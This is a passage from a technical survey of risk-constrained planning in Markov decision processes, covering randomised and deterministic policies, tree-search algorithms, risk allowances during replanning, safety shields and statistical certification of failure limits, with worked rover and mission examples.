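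Without mixing, part of the limit can remain unused. In one of Ono and colleagues' landing problems, the aim is to minimize the distance a rover must drive after landing to visit a set of science targets. Under a 1% limit, the best landing point had an expected drive of 637.8 metres and a failure risk of 0.99%. Under a 0.1% limit, the best point moved to a different science target, and the risk fell to 0.016%, less than a sixth of the limit. No penalty for failure gave a risk near 0.1%, because the best landing point jumps from one target to the other at a penalty of about 800 metres per failure. The expected drive under the 0.1% limit was 644.8 metres, and by their error bound, using the rest of the limit could shorten it by at most 0.67 metres.

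### The flag and the two policies

The penalty must apply once per episode, however long the agent remains in a forbidden region. A system that can leave the permitted region and return therefore needs the binary flag described earlier, which stays at 0 after the first violation. Schmid and colleagues implement the penalty in the last step of the dynamic programme, as a bonus of λ for any trajectory whose flag is still 1.

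The flag also reduces computation. After a violation the agent can no longer earn the bonus, so its best policy is the one with the lowest cost, whatever the value of λ. The planner computes that policy once and, for each new λ, recalculates the policy only for states where the flag is 1.

On the graph that showed why two deterministic policies are enough, λ is the slope of the line through the two policies in the best mixture. Both policies are equally good when λ is the penalty per unit of failure risk. A second limit would add a dimension to the graph, and the mixture might then need a third policy.

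Schmid and colleagues compared their exact method with Ono and colleagues' older one, which adds a penalty of λ for every step outside the permitted region. In the test, a simulated vehicle's cost is lowest in the middle of the map, which is also the forbidden area. With a required safety of 60%, the exact method found a policy with a cost of 4,122, and the older method found one with a cost of 5,822.

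The older approach loses reward because it doesn't use each policy's true probability of safety and because it applies its penalty more than once. At a required safety of 10%, its policy had a cost of 4,113. Using the true probability reduced the cost to 3,330, and applying the penalty only once reduced it to 1,522.

Penalising every step spent outside the safe region can favour the more dangerous policy. Suppose that in a three-step episode, one policy has a 10% chance of leaving the safe region at the first step and staying outside, and another has a 20% chance of leaving at the last step. With a penalty of λ per step, the expected penalties are 0.3λ and 0.2λ, so the planner chooses the policy that fails twice as often, and raising λ does not change that choice.

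These tests are hard for the older approach because the limits are loose and violations can last for many steps. In a path-planning problem with a 10% limit, Ono and colleagues calculated an upper bound of 8.70% on their policy's risk, and simulation gave 8.05%. If failure ends the episode, both methods apply the penalty λ only once, so they no longer differ.

### Why deterministic policies are harder to find

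Both exact methods may produce a policy that includes a random draw. An owner who accepts the objections to such policies, discussed earlier with the stop action, needs a deterministic policy, which is harder to compute.

Suppose an agent arrives at one of three sites with equal probability. It can then dig and risk failure, or stop without risk. The rewards below already account for the chance of failure.

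| Site | Failure probability if the agent digs | Expected reward if the agent digs |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9% | 100 |
| B | 8% | 80 |
| C | 7% | 68 |

The agent visits each site in a third of episodes, so under a 5% limit the failure probabilities of the chosen sites may add up to 15%. If the agent can randomise, the planner ranks the sites by reward per unit of risk and selects them in that order until it reaches the limit. The agent then always digs at A and digs at B in 75% of visits, earning 53.3 units on average. A deterministic agent cannot combine A with either of the other sites without exceeding the limit, so its best policy is to skip A, the most valuable site, and dig at B and C for 49.3 units. If the limit rises to 5.34%, its best policy becomes digging at A and C.

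Ranking the sites fails here, so the planner has to compare combinations of sites. Three sites give eight combinations, and 40 sites give about 1.1 trillion. This is the knapsack problem again, which is NP-hard.

Adding a penalty for failure doesn't solve this problem either. With a penalty just above 1,000 units the agent digs only at A, and with one just below 1,000 it digs at A and B. No penalty makes it dig at B and C. *Vulcan* gives a smaller example with one choice among three actions. The action of intermediate risk is the best one within the limit, but the planner selects the riskiest action at any penalty below 125 and the safest at any penalty above 125.

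For small problems, a mixed integer programme finds the best deterministic policy. It extends the linear programme with a 0-or-1 variable for each state and action, and allows only one action per state. The number of combinations of these variables grows exponentially with the number of states.

An approximation scheme lets the planner trade accuracy for speed. The standard scheme for the knapsack problem rounds each item's value and records the smallest weight that achieves each rounded total. The 2022 paper *A Fully Polynomial Time Approximation Scheme for Constrained MDPs* obtains a similar guarantee for deterministic policies under local transitions. In such problems, only a small, fixed number of states at any one time can lead to the same later states, so the branches of the plan hardly interact. The running time grows polynomially as the problem grows or the permitted error shrinks.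 Finding the exact optimum remains NP-hard under local transitions, even with only two steps.

A flipping-based policy limits randomness to a weighted coin toss between two actions in each state. This suits neural network policies because the network only has to output two actions and a weight, rather than a probability for every possible action. The agent still takes risks at random, so the policy doesn't satisfy an owner who insists on predictable behaviour.

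### Searching a tree under a risk limit

A drone that updates its map after every measurement can be in trillions of situations. A tree search starts from the present situation, adds possible actions and their outcomes as branches, and explores the promising ones further. A risk limit prevents the planner from evaluating each branch separately, because the risk allowed in one branch depends on how much the others use.

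If the other branches contribute ρ to the total failure probability, a branch that the agent reaches with probability P may have an execution risk of at most (Δ − ρ)/P. The rover from the earlier example has a 1% risk of failure on its first move and then reaches either the slope, in 19.8% of episodes, or flat ground. Under a 5% limit, the plan for the slope may have a risk of up to 12.2% if the plan for flat ground has a 2% risk, but only up to 4.2% if the plan for flat ground has a 4% risk.

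RAO∗, the 2016 algorithm by Santana and colleagues, searches for a policy that respects the limit, using two estimates for each unexplored branch. The first never underestimates future reward and guides the search towards good actions. The second never overestimates future risk, so the search removes a branch if this estimate exceeds the risk the branch may use. If the search runs to completion, it finds an optimal deterministic policy for a fixed number of steps. The algorithm works for partially observable MDPs (POMDPs), in which the agent has only a belief, a probability distribution over its possible states. *Risk-Aware Reasoning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) described it as the state of the art for chance-constrained POMDPs.

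An optimistic risk estimate never removes an action that the best policy needs, but it can leave dangerous actions in the tree, as *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning* (2022) points out. This matters if the search has to stop early. *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (2018) describes a case with a risk limit of 2/3 in which the search stops before exploring one important state. The search treats that state as risk-free, so it can accept an action that leads to a total failure probability of 3/4.

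Unlike RAO∗, which keeps an action until the search shows that it is too dangerous, a safety shield blocks an action until a calculation shows that it is safe enough. The shield in a planetary-rover project at NASA JPL calculates lower and upper bounds on the probability of completing a task safely, and allows an action only if the lower bound is above the required threshold. A shield is the better choice if the agent may have to act before the calculation finishes, although it may block good actions for a while.

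*Approximability of Constant-horizon Constrained POMDP* (Khonji, Jasour and Williams, 2019) shows how to turn a chance-constrained POMDP into one with a limit on an expected penalty, and gives an integer linear programme for the problem. It covers plans with a fixed number of steps, because POMDPs are intractable even to approximate when plans are long.

### Vulcan's limit for each history

*Vulcan* avoids the dependence between branches by testing each possible history on its own. A history is one complete sequence of states and actions. If the agent would survive all the actions in a history with probability S, the algorithm calculates

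(1 − S)/S

and rejects the history if the result exceeds the limit. A policy whose possible histories all pass this test is certain to keep its total failure probability within the limit.

The average of (1 − S)/S over all episodes, counting failed episodes as zero, equals the policy's failure probability. If no value exceeds Δ, the failure probability cannot exceed Δ. For a plan with only one safe history, the average is S × (1 − S)/S = 1 − S, the plan's failure probability.

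The test is stricter than the original limit. In the running example, (1 − S)/S is 5.15% for five actions and 4.10% for four, so under a 5% limit the agent may take only four, and its expected reward falls from 4.75 to 3.84 units. The test also rejects the earlier rover plan with a 10% risk on the slope and 2% on flat ground. The history that crosses the slope scores 12.2%, although the whole plan has a failure probability of only 4.6%. But a policy that passes keeps its execution risk within a constant limit at the start and at every later point.

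The owner can let the limit rise with the expected reward by supplying a concave function that never falls as the reward rises. Concavity means that the limit cannot rise faster at high rewards than at low ones. With a limit of 0.2% per unit of reward, for example, a policy worth 4 units may fail in up to 0.8% of episodes. The test then compares each history's score with the limit for that history's reward. The algorithm uses each action's average reward instead of the reward the agent received, so that one unlucky, low-reward outcome doesn't rule out a good action.

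Vulcan applies the test inside a Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures and takes more samples of actions that have done well. When a sampled history fails the test, the search deletes the last action in that history. If a situation has no actions left, the search deletes the action that led there.

The main test was a game with three slot machines, each with a small chance of breaking and ending the game. The player could stop at any time without risk and receive 0.25 units for each unused action. In games of two to eight actions, a version of the algorithm that searches every history earned 0% to 3.3% less than the best deterministic policy. In games of six actions, it ran about 600 times faster than the mixed integer programme.

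RAO∗ was about twice as fast as Vulcan in games of up to seven actions. With ten actions, RAO∗ took 3,516 seconds to find the optimum. Vulcan always returned a complete policy within 310 seconds, and these policies earned 1.2% less on average. In a simulated exploration mission with about 35 trillion possible histories, Vulcan found a policy in three minutes. These timings are from 2018, so the ratios are more useful today than the absolute times.

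A search that ends early guarantees that the policy respects the limit only in the situations it has explored. In the slot-machine game, the reported reward was sometimes higher after a short search than after a long one, because the short search had not yet found the unlikely outcomes that broke the limit. A high reported reward after a short search can therefore be a sign that the search has missed such outcomes.

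### Searches with learned predictions

The 2020 algorithm by Brázdil and colleagues learns to predict the future reward and risk from each state, so the search does not have to follow every branch to its end. At each step it grows a search tree and solves a linear programme over it. The programme has the same flow constraints as before, with histories in place of states, and uses the predicted values for reward and risk beyond the tree's leaves.

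Prediction errors therefore affect the policy directly. In the earlier example, there is a risky action that fails half the time, a safe sink and a 60% limit. If the predictor gives a future risk of 40% after the risky action succeeds and, wrongly, 10% in the safe sink, the programme chooses the risky action with a probability of 83.3%. With the correct risk of 0% for the sink, the probability would be 85.7%. This error makes the agent more cautious, but underestimating the risk would make it break the limit.

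When the predictions suggest that no policy meets the limit, the algorithm replaces the limit with the lowest failure probability it can find in the tree and continues. If the agent has a riskless stop action, a safe policy always exists, so the designer should make the agent stop instead of relaxing the limit.

The researchers compared their algorithm with an earlier tree search that solves a similar linear programme but does not learn. In a maze with 1,136 states and a 10% limit on failure risk, the earlier search failed in 65% of episodes, and in 41% when it ran five times as many simulations per decision. The new algorithm failed in 0.1% to 1% of episodes. In the largest maze, also with a 10% limit, it failed in 6.2% of episodes and took about one second per episode after 14 minutes of training.

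In the same maze, the average reward was 1,311 under the 10% limit and 1,276 with no limit. Removing a limit cannot reduce the best possible reward, so the search without a limit had not found the best policy. The researchers suggest that a tight limit can help because the search avoids risky regions and explores fewer states.

*ConstrainedZero* (2024) extends this approach to POMDPs. It trains a neural network to estimate the failure probability from the agent's belief, and uses the estimates to decide which actions the search may choose. It also adjusts the required level of safety during planning with adaptive conformal inference, a statistical method that tightens or loosens a threshold in response to its errors. According to the paper, the adjusted level may differ from the owner's target, but a fixed level doesn't guarantee safety either when the estimates are approximate.

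A later paper, *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* (2024), presents a method for searches that may have to stop at any moment. The method removes dangerous actions from the search tree, along with their contribution to the averages higher up, so that rewards from forbidden actions don't influence the agent's choice among the rest.

### Choosing a method

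If the earlier checks on the safest policy and the best policy without a limit don't resolve the problem, the choice of method depends mostly on the number of states and on whether the owner accepts a policy that involves a random draw.

| Problem | Suitable method | Guarantee | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few enough states for one large programme | Linear programme | Exact optimum | The policy may include a random draw |
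| Up to millions of states | Price of failure with bisection | Known maximum error | One run of dynamic programming for each price |
| Few states, no randomisation | Mixed integer programme | Best deterministic policy | Running time can grow exponentially |
| Local transitions, no randomisation | Approximation scheme | Chosen maximum error | Applies only to this type of problem |
| Too many states to list | *Vulcan* | Limit holds wherever the search has explored | Stricter than necessary |
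| Many states, with time to train | Search by Brázdil and colleagues | None | Depends on accurate predictions |
| Hidden state, few steps | RAO∗ | Best deterministic policy if the search finishes | May break the limit if it stops early |
| Hidden state, with time to train | *ConstrainedZero* | None on the exact limit | Needs substantial computing power |

An owner who rejects randomisation may not need a harder method than bisection, which already produces a deterministic policy that meets the limit. No policy that meets the limit can earn more than the mixture, so the difference between the two rewards is the most a harder method could add. In the running example, the five-action plan earns 4.75 units and the mixture 4.85, so a better deterministic policy could add at most about 2%. In the three-site problem, the safer policy digs only at A and earns 33.3 units, against 53.3 for the mixture.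 That gap is large enough to justify a mixed integer programme, which finds the deterministic policy that earns 49.3.

All these methods assume the transition probabilities are known. An agent that has to learn them faces a different problem, because it must use some of its allowed risk to find out how dangerous its actions are.

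## Keeping account of risk while the plan is carried out

An agent can exceed the risk limit even when every plan it makes respects that limit. Many agents replan after every action, most simply by solving the original problem again from the present state. In the running example, an agent that has survived its first action applies the 5% limit again and finds that it may take five more. After the second action, it may again take five more. The limit never stops it, so it continues to 99 units and fails in 63% of episodes, as it would with no limit.

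This error is hard to notice because every plan along the way had a failure probability of at most 4.9%, and the average reward is 36.6 units instead of 4.75, which looks like success. But the agent actually follows the 99-action plan, which nobody checked. *Vulcan* makes the related point that a planner that looks only a fixed number of steps ahead can guarantee the limit over those steps, but not over the whole episode unless it also estimates the risk that comes later.

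### The remaining allowance

An agent that replans needs a smaller limit each time. Suppose the limit is Δ and the agent has just survived an action with failure probability r. Before the action, its execution risk was r + (1 − r) × (execution risk afterwards). This had to be at most Δ, so the execution risk afterwards can be at most

Δ′ = (Δ − r)/(1 − r).

This is the remaining allowance. The numerator subtracts the risk already taken. The agent carries out the rest of the plan only if it survives, so one percentage point of later risk adds slightly less than one point to the total, and the denominator corrects for this. If r is larger than Δ, the allowance is negative and the agent may not take the action.

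| Units in hand | Remaining allowance | Risk in the rest of the five-action plan | Total risk, seen from the start, of planning five more actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00% | 4.90% | 4.90% |
| 1 | 4.04% | 3.94% | 5.85% |
| 2 | 3.07% | 2.97% | 6.79% |
| 3 | 2.09% | 1.99% | 7.73% |
| 4 | 1.10% | 1.00% | 8.65% |
| 5 | 0.10% | 0% | 9.56% |

After five actions the remaining allowance is 0.104%, and a sixth action would use 1%, so a deterministic agent stops. An agent that may randomise can take the sixth action with probability 0.104%/1%, or 10.4%, which matches the linear programme's solution. Replanning at every step with the remaining allowance therefore gives the original plan.

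With the logarithmic weights used earlier, the update subtracts each action's weight from the remaining capacity. Without the division by 1 − r, the agent would limit the sum of the failure probabilities, which is stricter.

### Dividing the allowance among several outcomes

Most actions can lead to more than one surviving state. The planner then gives each such state s′ its own allowance Δ(s′), subject to

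r + Σ P(s′) Δ(s′) ≤ Δ,

where P(s′) is the probability of reaching s′. After its first move, the rover from the earlier example has 4 percentage points of risk left to divide between the slope, which it reaches in 19.8% of episodes, and flat ground, which it reaches in 79.2%. An equal division gives both places an allowance of 4.04%. Giving the slope 10% and the flat ground 2.55% uses the same total.

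An unlucky branch may therefore receive more than Δ. The best division puts risk where it earns the most reward, which can be in the unlucky branch. In the inspection problem, an agent that finds a 2% leg has an allowance of 2%, because it cannot use more. An agent that finds a 20% leg has an allowance of 8%, so it can go in 40% of cases. The two results are equally likely, so the average allowance is 5%.

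The risk allowance can become very high in rare branches. Under a 5% limit on total risk, if 99% of episodes carry a 4.5% risk, the remaining 1% may carry a risk of 54.5%.

The agent has to divide its risk allowance among the possible outcomes before it learns which one occurs. Suppose the rover instead works out its allowance on arrival. If it arrives on the slope, it assumes that it would have stopped on flat ground, so it assigns all 4 percentage points to the slope and accepts a risk of up to 20.2%. If it arrives on flat ground, it assumes that it would have stopped on the slope, and accepts a risk of up to 5.05%. Each calculation is correct under its own assumption, but a rover that follows both fails in up to 1% + 4% + 4% = 9% of episodes.

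### When a plan looks wrong halfway through

An agent that keeps this account keeps to the limit set at the start, but its behaviour can look odd to someone who sees only its present situation. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) analyses an example, published by Haviv in 1996, in which the agent seems too timid. The system is equally likely to move to either of two places. In the first, the agent has no choices, earns nothing and spends 20% of its time in bad states. In the second, it can choose a course that earns $10 per step or one that earns $20 per step and spends 10% of its time in bad states. The limit on the expected share of time in bad states is 12.5%.

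The $20 course would bring the average to 15%, so the agent has to take the $10 course. Yet an agent that started in the second place could take the $20 course, because 10% is within the limit. The first place is the only reason to give up half the income, even though it can no longer affect an agent that has reached the second.

Chong and colleagues reply that once the agent is in the second place, the plan is still optimal for a problem with a limit of 5% instead of 12.5%. They doubt that this would satisfy Haviv. They cite Shapiro's requirement that decisions should not depend on scenarios the agent already knows cannot happen. They add that a residual limit can become unreasonably loose in states the agent is unlikely to reach. They advise constraining only what the agent can control, which Haviv's limit does not do.

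*Dynamic consistency for Stochastic Optimal Control problems* (2010) traces the inconsistency to a poor choice of state variable and restores consistency by choosing a better one. In the running example, the better variable is the remaining allowance. *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2015) uses a similar quantity, a "risk-to-go", to solve Haviv's example.

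The opposite complaint is that a plan looks too risky. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) describes a rover that can drive through tunnel A or tunnel B. Rocks do 10 units of damage, and the limit on expected damage is 5. Tunnel A has a 50% chance of being rocky, and a sensor reading is correct 80% of the time. The expected damage in A is 8 after a reading of rocks and 2 after a clear reading. Driving through A regardless of the reading has an expected damage of 5, which meets the limit, and earns 12 units in a simplified version of the problem. Committing to B at the start earns 10.

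In half of all runs, the rover therefore enters A just after learning that the expected damage there is 8, even though B is available. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction". If the rover replans after the reading, it switches to B but earns less on average than if it had committed to B at the start.

A random draw has the same effect as a sensor reading. In the running example, the best randomised policy selects a six-action plan in 10.4% of episodes, and an agent that draws this plan faces a risk of 5.85%. If the agent applies the 5% limit again after the draw, it drops the sixth action and loses the benefit of randomising. A second check would also cancel every run of the 20-action mission, which has a risk of 18.2%. Both plans are allowed under a limit set once at the start, because the policy has already divided the allowed risk among the plans it might draw.

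### Once at the start, or from every state

A limit set at the start suits the owner of a large fleet, for the reasons given earlier in favour of randomised policies. The argument for a limit that applies from every state is strongest when someone else bears the risk later. Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a robot that arrives in a crowded area. The people there do not benefit from the robot's average risk having been low when it set out.

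A limit on risk from every state differs from replanning with a fresh limit because it applies to the policy that the agent actually follows. The 99-action policy breaks this limit from the start until the agent holds 94 units, while the five-action plan meets it throughout.

Ho and colleagues propose a stricter rule. They subtract the expected cost of each action from the limit and require the expected cost of the rest of the plan to fit within what is left, after every possible sequence of observations. A low expected cost after some observations therefore can't offset a high one after others. They prove that under this rule some optimal policy is always deterministic, so choosing actions at random can't improve on it.

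The table applies the three rules to earlier examples, with a 5% limit and no discounting. It shows the best expected reward.

| Rule | Running example | 20-action mission | Inspection problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% limit at the start only | 4.85 | 22.5 | 65 |
| 5% limit from every state | 4.85 | 6.1 | 59 |
| Limit reduced by each risk taken | 4.75 | 0 | 49 |

Applying the limit from every state can work badly, as the 20-action mission shows. Before each of the first fifteen actions, the agent has to choose at random again whether to continue, because the failure risk over the rest of the mission would otherwise exceed 5%. It often stops after taking risks but before earning anything. The rule removes 73% of the reward and leaves the total failure probability at 5%.

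Ho and colleagues tested their rule against a standard method that applies the limit only at the start, and a version of it that updates the limit and replans at every step. A violation means that the expected cost of the actions taken exceeded the original limit.

| Test | Start only: violations, reward | Replanning: violations, reward | Recursive limit: violations, reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified cave | 51%, 12.00 | 0%, 6.12 | 0%, 10.00 |
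| Tunnels | 50%, 1.61 | 31%, 1.22 | 0%, 1.03 |
| Small rock-sampling task | 51%, 10.43 | 78%, 1.68 | 0%, 6.52 |

Comparing violation rates favours the recursive method, because only that method was designed to meet that definition. The rewards are more informative, and replanning earned less than the recursive method in the first and third tests. An agent that will replan anyway can therefore do better under a rule that accounts for replanning.

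Enforcing the risk limit from every state also makes learning harder. *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning* requires a deterministic policy that meets the same limit wherever possible and otherwise takes the least dangerous action. In its main example, an agent chooses between going left, towards failure, and right, towards a goal. Each step carries a penalty, so going left scores better because the episode ends sooner. The probability of failure must not exceed 85%. Going left once and then always right has a risk of 82%, which is within the limit, so the learner switches to going left. But going left every time has a risk of 89%, so the learner switches back to going right, and it keeps alternating without settling on a policy.

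This resembles the replanning error, because the learner judges one risky action on the assumption that all later ones will be cautious. Under the proposed remedy, recursive constraints, an action that has exceeded the limit in any earlier test stays excluded. The full algorithm estimates the risk of each action over one step, two steps and so on up to a chosen horizon, and excludes the action if any estimate is too high. In a grid-world test, the ordinary method wrongly classed its policies as safe for a wide range of limits around 80%, while the recursive version converged to policies that respected the limit. The drawback of the recursive version is its caution, because its risk estimates tend to be too high and exclusion is permanent.

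Gan and Mandal show that finding even a nearly optimal policy is NP-hard if the policy may depend only on the present state, but they give a polynomial-time algorithm for policies that may depend on the whole history, with a small permitted error in both the reward and the limits. The agent can carry two numbers instead of the full history, the expected reward and the expected cost still to come, and update them after each step.

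Their model also lets each state have its own limit. An owner could allow a 5% risk of failure at the start and 10% in every other state, which would permit the rover's plan for the slope but exclude the rare branch with a 54.5% risk. This seems a better compromise for most owners than applying 5% everywhere.

### Shields that ignore past risk

Shields can also replace a blocked action with a safer one, so the agent can learn or plan by any method. When no failure is acceptable, checking one action at a time is enough, because an agent stays safe if each action leads only to states from which it can remain safe. This reasoning does not apply when the limit is 5%.

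*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) studies a shield that permits an action if the agent can follow it in a way that keeps the risk over the next h steps within 5%. If no action qualifies, the shield permits those whose risk is within one percentage point of the safest action's. To keep the computation manageable, it ignores the risk that the agent has already taken.

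In the "crossroads" test, the agent chooses between two roads and then follows its choice for 100 steps. One road is safe, and the other earns more but can lead to an unsafe state. With a lookahead of up to 75 steps, the shield could detect the danger only after the agent could no longer change roads, so the final policy took the dangerous road and was unsafe in 40.1% of episodes, the same as with no shield. With a lookahead of 100 steps or more, it took the safe road and was never unsafe, but its reward fell from 9.57 to 5.12.

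A second test, "gravity", lets the agent end the episode early at one of two exits. The share of unsafe episodes fell from 47.1% with a 6-step lookahead to 4.0% with 100 steps and 1.5% with 200, while the reward fell from 24.61 to 1.24.

A longer lookahead solves the crossroads problem but doesn't help in the running example. The agent can stop without risk after any action, so the safest continuation always has a total risk of 1%, however long the lookahead is. The riskless stop makes a limit easy to satisfy, but it also makes a shield without memory useless, because the shield permits all 99 actions.

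### Shields that keep an account

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, show that even a shield with memory cannot always enforce a risk limit without interfering with agents that already meet it. Suppose an agent arrives at one of two places with equal probability, each place offers a safe action and one that is certain to fail, and the limit on the probability of failure is 50%. An agent that takes the fatal action at only one of the places meets the limit, while one that takes it at both always fails. When an agent proposes the fatal action at the first place, the shield cannot determine whether the agent would also take it at the second. If the shield permits the action, it has to block the fatal action at the second place, and so it interferes with an agent that would have taken it only there.

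No shield can therefore guarantee that total risk stays within the limit and still allow every safe policy. Heck and colleagues offer two partial solutions. An optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible in the branches it did not reach. It never blocks a safe policy, but it can let total risk exceed the limit, as happened when the rover used the whole allowance in both places. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about those branches. It guarantees the limit, but in their experiments it permitted no more than a shield that blocks all avoidable risk.

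They also build shields that gradually permit more actions, checking each addition against the most dangerous policy the enlarged shield would allow. Such a shield is safe if it changes only between episodes. If it changes after every step, it can allow unsafe policies, even though each version is safe by itself. In the two-place example, a shield that changed after every step could permit the fatal action in whichever place the agent reached.

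Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by making the agent divide its risk allowance in advance. They add to the state a "safety level" that starts at the risk limit. With each action, the agent also chooses a level for every possible next state. The probability-weighted average of these levels may not exceed the current level, and no level may be lower than the smallest risk achievable from its state. A failure state has a level of 1.

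In the running example, the rule for the first action is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × Δ′ ≤ 0.05, so the next level can be at most 4.04%, the same as the remaining allowance. After five actions the level is too low for a sixth, and the shield blocks it. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy that chooses actions based on the state and the safety level keeps the total risk within the limit. They also prove that the best such policy earns as much reward as the best safe policy without a shield, provided the values used for the smallest achievable risks are exact.

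In tests with limits from 0.1% to 5%, the shielded agent stayed within the limit throughout training and afterwards. The largest test, a version of Pac-Man, had more than 100,000 states even without the coins, which do not affect safety. Two standard methods for constrained learning also appeared to learn to stay within the limit, but neither found a high-reward policy in every test. The shielded agent usually learned a little more slowly than an unshielded one, and much more slowly in a bridge-crossing task where the direct route was too dangerous. The guarantee depends on knowing accurately how likely each action is to lead to danger.

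## Estimating failure probabilities and checking the limit

All the planning methods so far take the failure probabilities as given. Someone has to estimate them, usually from test runs or past missions. If a plan uses nearly the whole risk limit, even a small underestimate can hide the fact that it exceeds the limit. In the running example, five actions have a total failure probability of 4.90% if p is 1%. If p is really 1.1%, the total is 5.38% and the plan exceeds the limit.

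### How much data the fifth action needs

A plan of n actions, each with failure probability p, meets the limit Δ only if p is at most 1 − (1 − Δ)^(1/n). Under a 5% limit, that is 1.02% for five actions, 1.27% for four, 1.70% for three and 2.53% for two. If a designer estimates p at 1%, the true value can be about a quarter higher before a four-action plan breaks the limit, but only about a fiftieth higher for a five-action plan.

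Suppose the designer observes N actions and 1% of them fail. The standard error of the estimate is √(0.01 × 0.99/N), and the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval lies 1.645 standard errors above 1%. The designer needs about 630,000 observed actions to bring that upper end below 1.02%, and about 3,600 to bring it below 1.27%. (An exact binomial test raises the smaller number to about 4,700.) Even with that much data, if the true failure rate is 1%, the observed rate exceeds 1% about half the time, and then the test fails. For an 80% chance of passing, the designer needs more than twice as many observations.

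Justifying a fifth action would take 630,000 test actions, which on real equipment would include about 6,300 failures, and the fifth action adds only 0.91 units to the expected reward. Four actions is a better plan for most owners, unless they have a fast simulator that they trust. With less data, even four may be too many. Five failures in 500 observed actions also give an estimate of 1%, but the upper bound is about 2.1%, which allows only two actions and an expected reward of 1.96 units.

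The overshoot is small. An owner who picked 5% as a round number may not mind 5.38%, but one who has to prove compliance to a regulator will.

### Errors shared between actions

These calculations assume that p is one fixed number and that actions fail independently. If p is uncertain, an error in it affects every action at once. Suppose the agent contains a part that is equally likely to be sound, making p 0, or faulty, making p 2%. The average risk of the first action is then 1%, but the chance of surviving 99 actions is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.98⁹⁹, or about 57%, compared with 37% if p is known to be 1%.

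The shared error barely changes the total failure risk of the five-action plan, lowering it from 4.90% to 4.80%. It matters much more to an owner who runs many episodes with the same part. In 1,000 five-action episodes with a known p of 1%, the owner expects about 49 failures and has about a 5% chance of more than 60. With the uncertain part, the owner gets either no failures or about 96, so the chance of more than 60 is about one half.

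Survival is also evidence that the part is sound. After 99 successful actions, the probability that it is faulty has fallen from 50% to 12%, and the risk of the next action from 1% to 0.24%. With no risk limit, the agent should therefore never stop. At 99 units, one more action has an expected loss of 0.24 units and an expected gain of almost 1, and continuing is also better at every other total. This result depends on the possibility that p is exactly zero.

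Under the 5% limit, the agent can still take only five actions. A sixth would raise the total failure risk to 5.71%, because that total already includes the episodes in which a faulty part fails before the agent can learn anything from surviving.

Evidence from earlier tests does change the plan. After 100 test actions without a failure, the probability of a faulty part is 11.7%, and the agent can plan 27 actions within the limit. A single test failure shows that the part is faulty, and the agent can then plan only two. But the 27-action plan fails 42% of the time if the part is faulty. The owner has to decide whether the limit applies to the failure probability averaged over all possible values of p, or to the failure probability at each plausible value separately. If it applies to each value separately, the agent can plan only two actions as long as a faulty part remains plausible.

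### What stopped episodes leave out

An agent that stops early produces no data about later actions. In 1,000 episodes of the five-action plan, the designer sees the first action 1,000 times and the fifth about 961 times, but never sees the sixth. Statisticians call such observations censored because the episode ended before the event of interest could happen.

Censoring does not distort the estimate if the designer divides failures by all actions taken and uses the result only for the actions observed. The 1,000 episodes contain about 4,901 actions and 49 failures, which gives the correct estimate of 1%. A designer who looks only at the failed episodes finds that they lasted three actions on average and might conclude that p is about one third.

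Loosening the limit creates the danger. A 10% limit allows ten actions if p stays at 1%. If p is instead 1% for the first five actions and 3% afterwards, the old data look the same, but the ten-action plan fails in 18.3% of episodes. The designer has to test the later actions or have a physical reason to believe they are no riskier.

The record is also misleading if the agent stops because it has noticed danger. In the inspection problem, an agent that goes only when the inspection shows a 2% risk has a recorded failure rate of 2%, but an agent without the inspection would face an average risk of 11% on the same legs.

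Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Arrive and Survive*, found a similar counting error in contrastive reinforcement learning. This method teaches an agent to reach goals by treating the places it later reached in a run as examples of success. It samples these examples from the part of the run before any failure and gives every starting point the same total weight. With a discount factor of 0.99, a starting point ten steps before a failure should have a weight of 9.6%, and one with 500 safe steps ahead should have 99.3%. Equal weights therefore exaggerate the value of actions that reach the goal and crash soon afterwards.

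The researchers restored the missing weight, which they call the survival mass, both when learning values and when choosing actions. In twelve simulated robot tasks, their agents spent at least as much time at the goal as agents trained by the uncorrected method, and clearly more in nine of them. The program still takes one optimistic shortcut by counting the unseen future as survived when a run reaches its time limit. For a starting point 50 steps before the limit, about 60% of the sampled futures lie beyond that limit.

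### Testing whole episodes

The owner can avoid estimating each action's failure probability by running the finished policy from start to stop many times and counting failures. If the true failure probability is 5% or more, the chance of seeing no failure in 59 episodes is at most 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. So 59 episodes without a failure support a 5% limit with 95% confidence. The number of failure-free episodes needed for this confidence is roughly three divided by the limit, so a 0.1% limit needs about 3,000.

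A policy near the limit is unlikely to pass the test. The five-action plan meets the 5% limit but has only a 5% chance of completing 59 episodes without a failure. Even the one-action plan passes only 55% of the time. An owner can allow one failure in 93 episodes, or two in 124, with the same confidence. Certifying the four-action plan takes about 910 episodes, which contain 3,600 actions, the same number as before. Testing whole episodes therefore saves no data, but it doesn't require the risk to be the same for every action.

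The test episodes must be independent and have the same policy, stopping rule and conditions as the real ones. Suppose half of a fleet's rovers never fail and the other half fail in 12% of episodes, so the fleet's average is 6%. If the owner runs all 59 tests on one randomly chosen rover, the fleet passes half the time. If the owner picks a rover at random for each test, the fleet passes only 2.6% of the time.

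The owner must also choose the policy before the test. If a designer tests twenty policies that each fail in 6% of episodes, there is a 41% chance that at least one gets through 59 episodes without a failure. A policy chosen because it passed then needs another test on new episodes.

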